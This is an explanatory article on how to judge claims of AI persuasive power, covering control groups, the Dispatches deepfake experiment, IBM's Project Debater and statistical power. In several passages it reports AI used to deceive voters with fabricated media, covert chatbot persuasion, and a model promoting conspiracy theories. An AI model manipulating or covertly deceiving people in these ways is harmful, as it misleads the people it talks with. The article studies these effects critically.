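# Methodological pitfalls in demonstrations of AI persuasive power

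## What must a demonstration of AI persuasion establish?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. People are interested in AI persuasion mainly because they worry about elections, fraud and propaganda, though it could also be used to raise money for charity or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Broadcasters, AI companies and university researchers have all tried to show how persuasive AI can be.

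Demonstrations of AI persuasion vary widely. For a Channel 4 programme shown a week before the UK general election of July 2024, producers showed AI-generated campaign material to 25 undecided voters, and 23 of them said afterwards that they would vote the way the material pushed them, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest academic studies, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. The most effective instructions to the models moved average agreement with a political statement by 10.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the academic figure comes with an estimate of what participants would have said if nobody had tried to persuade them, even though the Channel 4 result sounds bigger.

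### What counts as persuasion

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This excludes coercion but includes both rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. They treat deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" in the same broad way.

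Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something quite different. The moral difference matters, but the broad definition is more practical for measuring persuasive power. An AI instructed to change someone's mind will probably use both, and Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line always separates them, since a chatbot can mislead with true facts if it selects them one-sidedly. The usual measurements also record only how far an answer moves on a scale, not whether a sound argument or a lie moved it. Showing that AI manipulates people therefore requires examining what the AI wrote as well as how far its readers' answers moved.

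### Four claims that sound alike

"AI can change people's minds" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about AI persuasion is that at least one person thinks differently because of something an AI wrote. It would be surprising if this were false, since people change their minds after reading leaflets and horoscopes. A single vivid case can make the claim plausible, but it can do little more.

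A stronger claim is that AI moves people on average. This can be false even when AI has moved many individuals, because some may shift towards a position while others shift away from it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, gives an extreme case in which a treatment moves every man up by one and every woman down by one. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, although the treatment has moved everybody. If the average effect is above zero, however, the AI must have moved at least one person.

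A claim that AI is more persuasive than another persuader depends heavily on who that persuader is. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot increased average support for giving undocumented immigrants access to cheaper college tuition. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy increased it by about as much, so the chatbot had no detectable advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models were more persuasive than both champion debaters and professional canvassers in written conversation. A study that doesn't compare AI with another persuader offers no direct evidence about which is more persuasive.

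The most consequential claim for elections is that AI will shift public opinion in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to sit through the conversation. Suppose such a conversation raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points among those who have it, but only 2 in 100 voters ever do. Support across the whole electorate then rises by 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points. This estimate doesn't account for replies from the other side, which might also use chatbots.

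Vargiu and Nai (2025) similarly note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that, outside controlled studies, people often choose whether to engage with a persuasive AI, and many other messages compete for their attention. Because of this gap, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an eight-week field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, in which people used a chatbot for their own purposes. A large average effect in a paid study is therefore a reason to take the population claim seriously, but it doesn't measure how many people the persuasion would reach.

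### What would have happened otherwise

All four are claims about cause, and a cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. The name for that difference is the treatment effect: the difference between how people answer or act after an attempt at persuasion and how they would have answered or acted without it. For a single person *i*, write Y<sub>i</sub>(1) for the answer after the attempt and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) for the answer the same person would have given without it. The effect on that person is

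τ<sub>i</sub> = Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0)

At any given moment, a voter either has talked with the chatbot or has not, so nobody can observe the voter's views under both conditions. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It means that nobody can directly check even the claim that AI changed one particular person's mind, however sincerely that person reports it.

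Averages offer a way round. The average of all the individual differences equals the difference between two averages,

average τ = average Y(1) − average Y(0)

and two separate groups of people can supply those. Researchers divide the participants at random. The treatment group meets the persuasion, while the control group gets no persuasion or has an unrelated conversation. Since chance alone decides who goes where, the control group's average answer is a fair estimate of what the treatment group would have said if left alone. The groups need not match person for person, as EGAP stress, and in practice they never quite do. What would ruin the estimate is letting participants choose. People who volunteer to argue with a chatbot may already be more open to its case than people who decline.

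In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people say whether they support a new tram line in their city. A randomly chosen half then chat with an AI that argues for the line, while the other half chat with the same AI about cooking. Two weeks later, everyone answers the question again.

| Group | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the tram line | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
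| Chat about cooking | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| Treatment effect | | | 12 − 7 = 5 points |

The AI's arguments did not cause the 7-point rise among the people who talked about cooking. A favourable story in a local newspaper may have caused it, or the first questionnaire may have set people thinking. The treatment group had the same two weeks and answered the same questionnaire, so the best estimate is that 7 of its 12 points would have happened without the AI and that the AI caused the other 5.

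Without the cooking group, the demonstration would have reported an effect of 12 points, more than double the actual effect. The treatment group of 500 had a net gain of 60 supporters, and the AI accounts for 25 of them, though no interview could identify which 25. Comparing before with after can also hide an effect. If a scandal had cut support in the control group by 5 points while the treatment group stayed at 40 per cent, the comparison would have shown no change, but the AI's effect would still have been 5 points. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, a lecture from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, warns that comparing before with after is rarely a good way to assess impact.

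The control group's conversation about cooking matters too. Without it, only the treatment group would have spent ten minutes with a novel piece of technology, so the groups would have differed in more than the argument. In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also had the control group chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.

### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

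Researchers report effects in three main units, and the same result can look modest in one and large in another. Scale points measure distance along an answer scale, such as the step from 3 to 4 on a five-point agreement scale. Percentage points measure a change in the share of people who give a certain answer or take a certain action, as in the tram example. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and dividing an effect by it gives a common unit for studies that use different scales. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

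Velez and colleagues report one result in three ways. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved people by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a hypothetical vote, the effect was 21 percentage points. The vote figure looks much larger because it counts people who crossed the line between supporting the policy and not supporting it, and moving one step on the scale can be enough to cross it.

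Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement on a 0–100 scale and loosely called each point a percentage point, as other studies do. A rise of 10 on such a scale does not mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides, since everyone might have moved from 20 to 30 and stayed opposed. Comparing that 10 with the 21 from the hypothetical vote therefore does not show that one chatbot was twice as persuasive as the other, because the two numbers measure different things.

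### What researchers measure, and where

A stated outcome is what participants say they believe, support or intend to do, while a behavioural outcome is what researchers observe them do, such as giving money or signing a petition. A larger effect on one does not necessarily mean a larger effect on the other. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both support for real petitions and signatures on them, and the versions of the AI that raised support most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures.

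Some evaluations ask raters how persuasive a message seems, rather than measuring belief or behaviour. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the risks of its o1 model, because earlier research found that these ratings are rarely correlated with how far a message changes minds. They could therefore make a model look more or less persuasive than it is.

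In a survey experiment, researchers assign recruited participants to a message or conversation inside a questionnaire and ask them questions about it there. A field experiment is a randomised study in which people encounter the persuasion during their ordinary activities, although researchers may still use a questionnaire to record the result. Survey experiments are quicker and give researchers more control, but EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* cautions that their findings are not guaranteed to hold in the outside world.

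Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting the data. If researchers also report every analysis they planned, it stops them from choosing the best-looking analysis after seeing the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists reporting all planned analyses among the key features of preregistration.

### How a demonstration can mislead

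A demonstration can give a false picture of AI's persuasive power in at least seven ways:

1. The sample is small, so luck can produce a striking result or hide a real one. Such a study has low statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.
2. The participants are undecided, or for some other reason easier to move than the people the conclusion is about.
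3. Participants guess what the study expects of them and answer accordingly. The resulting change in answers is a demand effect.
4. The comparison is weak: there is no control group, or the rival persuader never had a fair chance.
5. The evidence stops at stated outcomes, and nobody checks whether people act differently.
6. There is no follow-up, which leaves persistence unknown, that is, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement.
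7. The organisers guarantee exposure, so the result leaves out everyone who, in ordinary life, would never have started the conversation.

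## What have televised and staged demonstrations shown?

### The Dispatches experiment

Channel 4's experiment on 25 undecided voters took place in Southend-on-Sea in April 2024 and aired on 27 June as *Can AI Steal Your Vote?*, an edition of the current-affairs series Dispatches. The participants lived in 12 households. For two weeks the production company, Kalel Productions, tried to push six households towards Labour and the other six towards the Conservatives.

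The participants did not know any of this. According to the New Statesman (2024), a political magazine, they thought the researchers wanted their reactions to "news and campaign material". *Does AI really pose a risk to democracy?* (2024), a viewer's account on the party blog Lib Dem Voice, adds that the producers promised them social media content the parties had not yet released. This cover story gave participants a reason not to worry if a startling new policy was missing from the news. One man did look up a claim about Angela Rayner, then Labour's deputy leader, and found nothing to support it.

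Much of the material consisted of deepfakes, realistic but fabricated recordings of real people. Households in the Labour group saw Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announce a £35 charge for doctors' appointments. Those in the Conservative group saw Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, announce a 5 per cent "social care" tax on people earning over £50,000. Both groups also heard fake "hot mic" recordings, in which a leader seemed to be talking privately, unaware that a microphone was on. The production team told Broadcast that participants doubted these recordings more than the videos but that the recordings had a stronger effect, because people thought they were hearing something secret. Kalel also gave every participant Echo, a specially built social media app on which ChatGPT wrote most of the messages.

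At the end of the two weeks, the participants voted in a mock election. According to Lib Dem Voice, they had to choose between Labour and the Conservatives and learned about the deception only afterwards. All but two voted the way the producers had pushed them to.

The New Statesman inferred that AI's success rate with floating voters could be as high as 92 per cent. That figure is 23 divided by 25, and it counts every vote that went the intended way as an effect of the deepfakes. With only two parties on the ballot, some people would have voted that way anyway. If the participants had been evenly torn between the parties, about half would have counted as successes without seeing any deepfakes. Apple TV's description of *Can AI Steal Your Vote?* (2024) is more careful, presenting the programme only as an illustration of the effect AI "could have" on the 12 households.

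Pushing the two groups in opposite directions makes the result harder to dismiss. A national swing to Labour that spring might explain the Labour group's votes, but not the other group's votes for the Conservatives. If the producers had assigned households at random, the gap between the groups would be a rough estimate of how much the choice of campaign mattered, though a very uncertain one with 12 households. If they instead gave each household the campaign that seemed more likely to work on it, much less persuasion could have produced the same count. Kalel, Broadcast and the New Statesman don't explain how the producers divided the households. They also don't mention a group that saw ordinary material or any check on how anyone voted in the real election in July.

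The experiment tested fabricated media, not a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote posts that participants read, but nobody describes them arguing with it or asking it questions. The fakes also worked differently from an argument, because anyone who believes that the prime minister plans to charge £35 for a doctor's appointment has a sensible reason to vote against him. The result therefore mostly reflects how believable the fakes were.

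The producers also didn't compare AI fakes with fakes made in other ways. Two survey experiments with 5,724 American respondents made that comparison in autumn 2020. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfakes worsened opinions of the politician they targeted, but that other kinds of fake news and traditional attack adverts did so to a similar degree. Deepfakes have improved since, so a new comparison might come out differently. Even so, Martin Turner, an executive producer of the Dispatches programme, told Broadcast that the material wasn't really different from existing misinformation and that AI had just made it quicker, easier and more convincing.

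### Project Debater

IBM staged a different kind of demonstration in 2018 and 2019, several years before ChatGPT, with Project Debater, a system that debated people aloud. It had no internet connection during a debate. After receiving the motion, it searched a stored library of about 300 million articles for relevant claims and evidence, assembled them into a speech and delivered it in a synthetic voice. It then listened to its opponent and composed a rebuttal.

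The first public event, held in June 2018 at IBM's San Francisco office, consisted of two debates. Each side had four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to sum up. Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion, argued against subsidising space exploration, and Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debater, argued against expanding telemedicine. The audience voted on how well each side had performed and on whether their own positions had changed.

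In the second debate, Ovadia won over two people on balance and the machine won over nine, out of an audience of a few dozen, according to Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition*. A much shorter summary, ArtsJournal's *AI Debates Humans… And Wins*, describes the nine as undecided, but the longer report doesn't. The difference matters because undecided people usually have less of an opinion to give up.

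Neither number shows much. The machine lost ground in one debate and gained it in the other on the same day, and the topic, the opponent or luck could account for the difference. The Irish Times also noted that many IBM employees were in the room and may have been rooting for the machine. Neither side knew the motions beforehand, but according to the BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*, IBM had drawn up a list of around 100 topics on which it thought the machine's library would support a meaningful debate. KQED's *IBM Computer Proves Formidable Against 2 Human Debaters* pointed out that the company was not trying to declare a winner, though some headlines did.

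The best-known contest followed on 11 February 2019, at a San Francisco theatre on the first day of an IBM conference. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, argued that they shouldn't. Both had 15 minutes to prepare. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the audience at about 800, while Government Technology says about 700, of whom only 416 voted both before and after. Felix's *‘Should we subsidise pre-schools?’* (2019), an article in a London student newspaper, gives the totals:

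| Position on preschool subsidies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won, even though twice as many people still agreed with the machine's side as with his. The audience also voted on who had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, and the machine won that vote by 58 per cent to 20. People moved towards Natarajan's side despite apparently learning more from the machine.

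Delivery may be part of the reason. According to Fortune (2019), a human's biggest advantage over Project Debater was the ability to speak with emotion, using tone and pauses. A spoken debate tests voice and stage presence as well as the quality of the arguments, which is one reason the result is weak evidence about written conversations with today's chatbots.

### Scoring by vote swing

The 2019 debate used the scoring system of Intelligence Squared US, which hosted it and is now called Open to Debate. Audience members state their position before and after the debate, and the side that gains the most support wins. This system is attractive because if only the final vote counted, a speaker could win just by defending what the audience already believed.

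The system is easy to misread. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the two debaters appeared to have fought to a draw, because 17 per cent of the audience had changed their minds on each side. But the undecided share was unchanged, so one side's net gain of 17 points was the other side's net loss.

A deeper problem is that the side that starts with fewer supporters has more people to win over. Natarajan began with 13 per cent of the audience and could have gained up to 87 points, while Project Debater began with 79 per cent and could have gained at most 21.

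Suppose the two speakers were exactly equal, in the sense that each converted the same fraction *p* of the other's supporters, and ignore the undecided. Natarajan would gain *p* × 79 points from the machine's side and lose *p* × 13 points from his own:

Natarajan's net gain = 79*p* − 13*p* = 66*p*

This equals the actual swing of 17 points if *p* is about 0.26. So if each debater had converted roughly a quarter of the other's supporters, Natarajan would have won by the margin he did without being more persuasive than the machine. The totals are equally consistent with Natarajan converting 17 of the 79 points on the other side and the machine converting nobody. The organisers had before-and-after votes from 416 people, so they could have distinguished these two cases by counting how many people moved in each direction.

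Some of the movement between votes may not have been persuasion. If a similar small share of each camp answers carelessly or wavers, more people will leave the large camp than the small one. Audience members can also manipulate the score by hiding their real opinion in the first vote and revealing it in the second.

The political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) looked at 119 Intelligence Squared debates in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* and found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it. The pattern was strongest for science and technology and much weaker for politics and economics, where popular positions gained support about as often as unpopular ones. Preschool subsidies seem closer to politics and economics, so Natarajan's low starting point may have helped him less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

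Natarajan's swing was also unusually large. Drutman measured each side's share of the people who had a view and found an average swing of 10.3 points to the winner, with a median of 7.6 for political topics. On the same measure, support for the preschool motion fell from 86 to 67 per cent, a swing of about 18 points. Natarajan may well have been more persuasive that night, but the score can't separate his skill from his starting position.

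The swing also does not measure the treatment effect of listening to the machine. Both speakers were trying to persuade the same audience, and no comparable audience heard only one of them or neither. The swing therefore reflects their combined effect, and a persuasive speaker can still lose support in such a debate. Project Debater might have raised support for subsidies if it had spoken unopposed.

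IBM later had 15 people judge speeches by Project Debater and three human experts on nearly 80 topics. According to Scientific American, the machine scored well on opening statements but slightly below the humans on average. Using so many topics made the result less dependent on any single motion. However, the judges rated the speeches and did not record whether their own opinions had changed.

In November 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued both sides of a motion at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society in England. The motion was that AI would bring more harm than good. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, describes how the system sorted more than 1,100 arguments submitted online, condensed them into five themes for each side and gave both opening speeches. Two people on each team then took over. The audience of 300 narrowly rejected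 the motion, with 52.1 per cent against.

This vote can't show how persuasive the machine was, because it had argued for both sides. Kahn also reports no vote before the debate, so we can't calculate a swing. The event did show that software could organise many public comments into two coherent cases, though it made mistakes, at one point using an argument about bias in AI as a point in AI's favour. Showing this was closer to IBM's purpose, since the company planned to sell the technology to businesses that wanted to know what their customers or employees thought.

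### The case for demonstrations

A single clear case is enough to show that something is possible, so a demonstration with that purpose needs neither a large sample nor a control group. Project Debater showed that a machine could prepare a speech on a motion at 15 minutes' notice and respond to a human opponent. Chris Reed, a computer scientist who watched the 2019 debate and had no part in the research, called the work "a tour de force of innovative engineering" despite the machine's evident missteps, a judgement that did not depend on how the audience voted.

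Dispatches also made a strong case that political fakes had become easy to produce. Turner had never made such material before, yet he created most of it himself with publicly available tools. He told Broadcast that when leading AI companies introduced new restrictions during production, he switched to open-source software in half a day and got slightly worse but usable results. Although he had a television production behind him and a specialist company helped with the hot mic recordings, the programme makes it hard to maintain that only governments or film studios could make a convincing fake.

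It is much harder to show that the fakes changed even one person's vote. The most suggestive evidence is Turner's recollection that, after the producers revealed the deception, some participants said "I know it's fake, but the anger is real" and that it would still affect their vote. This makes it plausible that a fake can keep influencing people after they learn the truth, but it doesn't show how common such reactions are or whether the anger lasted until polling day.

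Dispatches returned to AI in October 2025 with a programme about automation and jobs, which ended by revealing that its presenter was AI-generated. Channel 4 described this as a stunt to show how convincing AI had become, and Advanced Television's *Channel 4’s Dispatches deploys AI presenter* (2025) quotes a defence of it as a "useful reminder" of how easily audiences can be fooled. The stunt showed that producers could use an artificial presenter for a whole documentary, but it didn't test persuasion. To find out how many viewers were fooled, the producers would have had to ask them before the reveal.

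Journalists sometimes serve as their own test subjects, on purpose or by accident. In 2024, a New Statesman writer listened for a week to what seemed to be Arnold Schwarzenegger's podcast before noticing that the delivery was oddly flat and discovering that the voice was artificial. One such experience is enough to show that a synthetic voice can deceive an attentive listener for several episodes. It is harder to draw conclusions from a reporter who deliberately lets a chatbot try to change their mind, because the reporter knows the purpose of the test and has a story to write. Such a report can still be valuable because it records the chatbot's tactics, which an average effect leaves out.

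Televised demonstrations can also inform people who would never read a paper on survey experiments. Times Higher Education's *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation* called the 2024 Dispatches programme "simple but effective" and credited it with raising awareness of deepfakes. That effect on viewers seems likely, but establishing it would require a comparison with people who hadn't watched.

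A programme that teaches people to doubt fabricated footage could also lead them to doubt genuine footage. One participant said after the reveal that she would find it hard to believe anything she saw in future, according to Lib Dem Voice. Nick Parnes, Kalel's chief executive, told Broadcast that the biggest fear his team had heard about was that voters would become sceptical of everything politicians say and lose faith in democracy.

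## How much can a small sample show?

Many public demonstrations of AI persuasion involve only a few dozen people, and some consist of a single conversation. Two small groups can give quite different answers because of who happens to be in each, even if nobody has tried to persuade either of them. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

Suppose that half of all people support a policy and that an AI's arguments for it have no effect. Researchers put six people in the treatment group and six in the control group. In about 39 per cent of such experiments, the number of supporters in the two groups will differ by at least two, a gap of 33 percentage points or more. With 600 people in each group, a gap of 6 points or more would occur less than one time in 20.

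### What 12 people can show

Suppose that in the experiment with 12 people, five of the six who talked to the AI support the policy afterwards, compared with one of the six in the control group. If the AI had no effect, these six supporters would have supported the policy whichever group they joined. There are 924 ways to pick six people out of 12 for the treatment group. Of these, 36 put exactly five supporters in it and one puts all six there. Another 37 are equally lopsided in the other direction, so luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven in 74 cases out of 924, or about 8 per cent of the time.

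This calculation, called Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A split of five to one among 12 people has a p-value of 0.08, so it isn't significant, but a split of six to none would be, at about 0.002. A tiny sample can therefore make luck an unlikely explanation, but only if the difference is very large. Luck isn't the main weakness of the Dispatches result, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 23 times in 25 only about once in 100,000 attempts.

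A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value because it shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If 100 studies each calculated a 95 per cent interval, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true value. If 9 people out of 12 (75 per cent) switch sides, the interval for the share of similar people who would switch runs from about 43 to 95 per cent, so the AI might win over fewer than half of them or nearly all. If 900 people out of 1,200 switch, the share is the same but the interval runs only from about 72 to 77 per cent.

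These intervals account only for chance. They can't show how many of the nine would have switched without the AI. Their calculation also treats each person's answer as independent of the others'. People who live together talk to each other, so two members of one household usually provide less information than two strangers.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of at least 80 per cent, or four chances in five of detecting an effect of the size they expect. For a comparison of average answers in two equal groups, the required sample is

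n per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD units. The number 15.7 comes from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true effect. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n) SD. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of estimates to clear that bar, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.80² / d², which is 15.7 / d².

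The required sample size differs greatly between the two effects that Velez and colleagues compared. A study needs about 121 people per group to detect the 0.36 SD effect of their single openly persuasive conversation, but about 13,600 per group to detect the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. An effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people, because the formula squares d.

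Yet Velez and colleagues estimated the smaller effect with only 2,566 people in total. They could do this because they had six measurements of each participant's views on basic income from before the treatment. Most of the differences between people's final answers already exist at the start, since someone who liked the policy in July will probably like it in September. Adjusting for an earlier measurement that has a correlation of r with the final answer multiplies the required sample by (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.5 cuts the 13,600 people per group to about 10,200, 0.7 to about 6,900, and 0.9 to about 2,600.

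The standard error in the field experiment was 0.018 SD. A plain comparison of groups that size, without the earlier measurements of participants' views, would have given about 0.04 SD and needed roughly four or five times as many participants to match the study's precision. Asking people for their views beforehand is therefore one of the cheapest ways to improve a study, although it may alert them to its topic.

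Even with this help, the effect of covert persuasion was at the edge of what the experiment could detect. The 95 per cent interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The result passed the conventional threshold comfortably only because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction. The top of the interval is more informative than the bottom, because it shows that the true effect, whether or not it is zero, is very unlikely to be near 0.36 SD.

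A small study could not have supported that conclusion. With 50 people per group, no earlier measurements and the same estimate of 0.034, the interval would have run from −0.36 to 0.43 SD. That range includes no effect, an effect as large as that of the open conversation, and an equally large effect in the opposite direction. So a small study that finds no significant effect does not show that AI can't persuade people.

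The choice of outcome also affects statistical power. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the estimated effect of covert persuasion on the hypothetical vote was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, although the same participants showed a significant effect on the full index of three questions. A single question is noisier than three, and a yes-or-no answer misses anyone whose opinion shifted too little to change their vote. Demonstrations that count switched votes therefore combine few participants with one of the least sensitive measures available.

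Even a large study can have too few participants to compare subgroups reliably. In the field experiment, covert persuasion moved participants who trusted the platform by 0.060 SD and those who didn't by 0.021 SD. The first effect is nearly three times the second, but the p-value for the difference was 0.38, so chance could easily have produced it.

### Why small studies find large effects

Small studies can miss real effects, and the effects they do find will tend to be too large if people pay attention only to significant results. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, the statisticians Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an overestimate of an effect's size a Type M error, for magnitude, and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. The exaggeration ratio is the factor by which a significant estimate can be expected to exceed the true effect.

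With 50 people per group and no baseline measurements, the standard error is 0.2 SD, so only estimates beyond about 0.39 SD are significant. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, any significant estimate must be more than eleven times the size of the true effect. The table shows results for this design under three possible true effects.

| True effect | People per group for 80% power | Power with 50 per group | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
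|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 44% | 0.54 SD (1.5 times too large) | Under 0.1% |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 8% | 0.48 SD (about 5 times) | 9% |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 5% | 0.47 SD (about 14 times) | 31% |

The average significant estimate is close to half a standard deviation in every row, although the largest true effect is more than ten times the smallest. So a significant estimate of that size from a study this small gives little idea, on its own, of how persuasive the AI really was.

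These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin regard finding a reasonable one as the hardest part. They recommend basing it on outside information rather than the study's own estimate, which may be too large. For chatbots, researchers could easily disagree about the guess, since 0.36 and 0.034 are both reasonable for different situations.

The exaggeration comes from selecting for statistical significance, not from the small sample itself. If researchers reported every estimate with its interval, significant or not, small studies would be right on average, though individually imprecise. Gelman takes a similar position in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016). He objects to summarising data by significance at all, so he wouldn't typically use the tools from the paper with Carlin directly, though he recommends them to others.

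### Selective publication and selective editing

Suppose 20 teams each run a study with 50 people per group, and the true effect is 0.034 SD. On average, about one team will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers will see a single study with an effect of around half a standard deviation. The effect may even be in the opposite direction, with the AI appearing to push people away from its own position.

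Selection can also happen inside a single study. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers ask ten unrelated questions, they have a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck. Preregistration guards against this.

Television editing can make a rare result look typical. Suppose a producer films 20 conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in a dramatic change of mind. The chance of getting at least one dramatic scene is 88 per cent. If the programme shows only that scene, viewers can't tell that most of the other conversations produced no such change. The producer hasn't faked anything, and the participant may be sincere.

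Editors can tell viewers how many conversations they filmed and how all of them ended. Asking them to broadcast 18 dull conversations as well would be unreasonable, since they are supposed to choose interesting material. The count in Dispatches covered all 25 participants, so viewers learned more than they would have from a single vivid scene.

### Issues, models and persuaders are samples too

A study with thousands of participants may still have a sample of only one policy and one chatbot. Its result is then precise for that policy and that chatbot, but any conclusion about political issues or AI in general relies on a single example of each.

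A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot's true effect varies from issue to issue, with a standard deviation of 0.15 SD. If researchers pick k issues at random and have n people in each group, their uncertainty about the effect on a typical issue is

√(0.15² / k + 2 / n)

With 5,000 people per group and one issue, the uncertainty is about 0.15 SD, nearly all of it from the choice of issue. Recruiting a million more people would hardly reduce it. Spreading the original participants over 50 issues would cut it to about 0.03 SD.

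Hackenburg and colleagues studied 19 models across 707 political issues. That variety supports their broad conclusions at least as much as the number of participants does. Velez and colleagues studied only universal basic income, although participants in their covert persuasion group had more than 92,000 sessions with the chatbot. They chose the policy partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarising issues. That expectation is plausible, but it rests on earlier persuasion research, because an experiment on one issue can't show how effects vary between issues.

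Models differ as well. Before launching the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 people in single conversations about basic income. Compared with an unrelated conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. Some of that gap may be chance, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. But a team that tested only one of the models could have reported either number as the persuasive power of "AI".

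The choice of model can determine whether an experiment finds any persuasion. In three experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A version without safety restrictions was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the standard version had very similar effects. A later version of the paper added newer models, and one of them, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory, so the GPT-4o results alone don't show that safety restrictions fail to prevent this kind of persuasion.

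The human persuaders in a study are also a sample, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledged when they compared AI with debaters and canvassers. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, quotes them as limiting their claim to the most "expert humans we could recruit". Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the study covered nearly 20,000 conversations and that AI moved people's views about 5 points more than the human experts did.

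The number of human persuaders, not just the number of conversations, affects how well that lead would hold up with other experts. If the true persuasive effects of 20 experts had a standard deviation of 4 points, their average would be uncertain by about 0.9 points, however many conversations each expert held. An error of that size couldn't explain a 5-point lead. It would be much harder to show that no human could match the AI, because the best persuader alive probably wasn't among those recruited.

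### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, which reduces the influence of luck in any single study. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that directly compared messages from language models with messages from people. They narrowed 112 search results to seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates in total.

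The average difference between AI and humans in the pooled experiments was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Neither was clearly more persuasive on average. The comparison doesn't measure how persuasive either was on its own, because it was between AI and human persuaders and didn't use a control group.

The results also vary a lot between experiments. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76 per cent, which means that about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true difference in a new experiment of the same kind could plausibly be anything from 0.2 SD in favour of humans to 0.25 SD in favour of AI. This range is much wider than the interval around 0.02 because that interval describes only the average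 across experiments.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the topic, or the format (conversation or single message) explained these differences. None had a significant effect on its own. A statistical model combining all three accounted for 82 per cent of the variation and suggested that AI did better in conversation. Tadepalli relies on this result to explain why newer studies, which test the latest models in live conversations, find AI more persuasive than humans.

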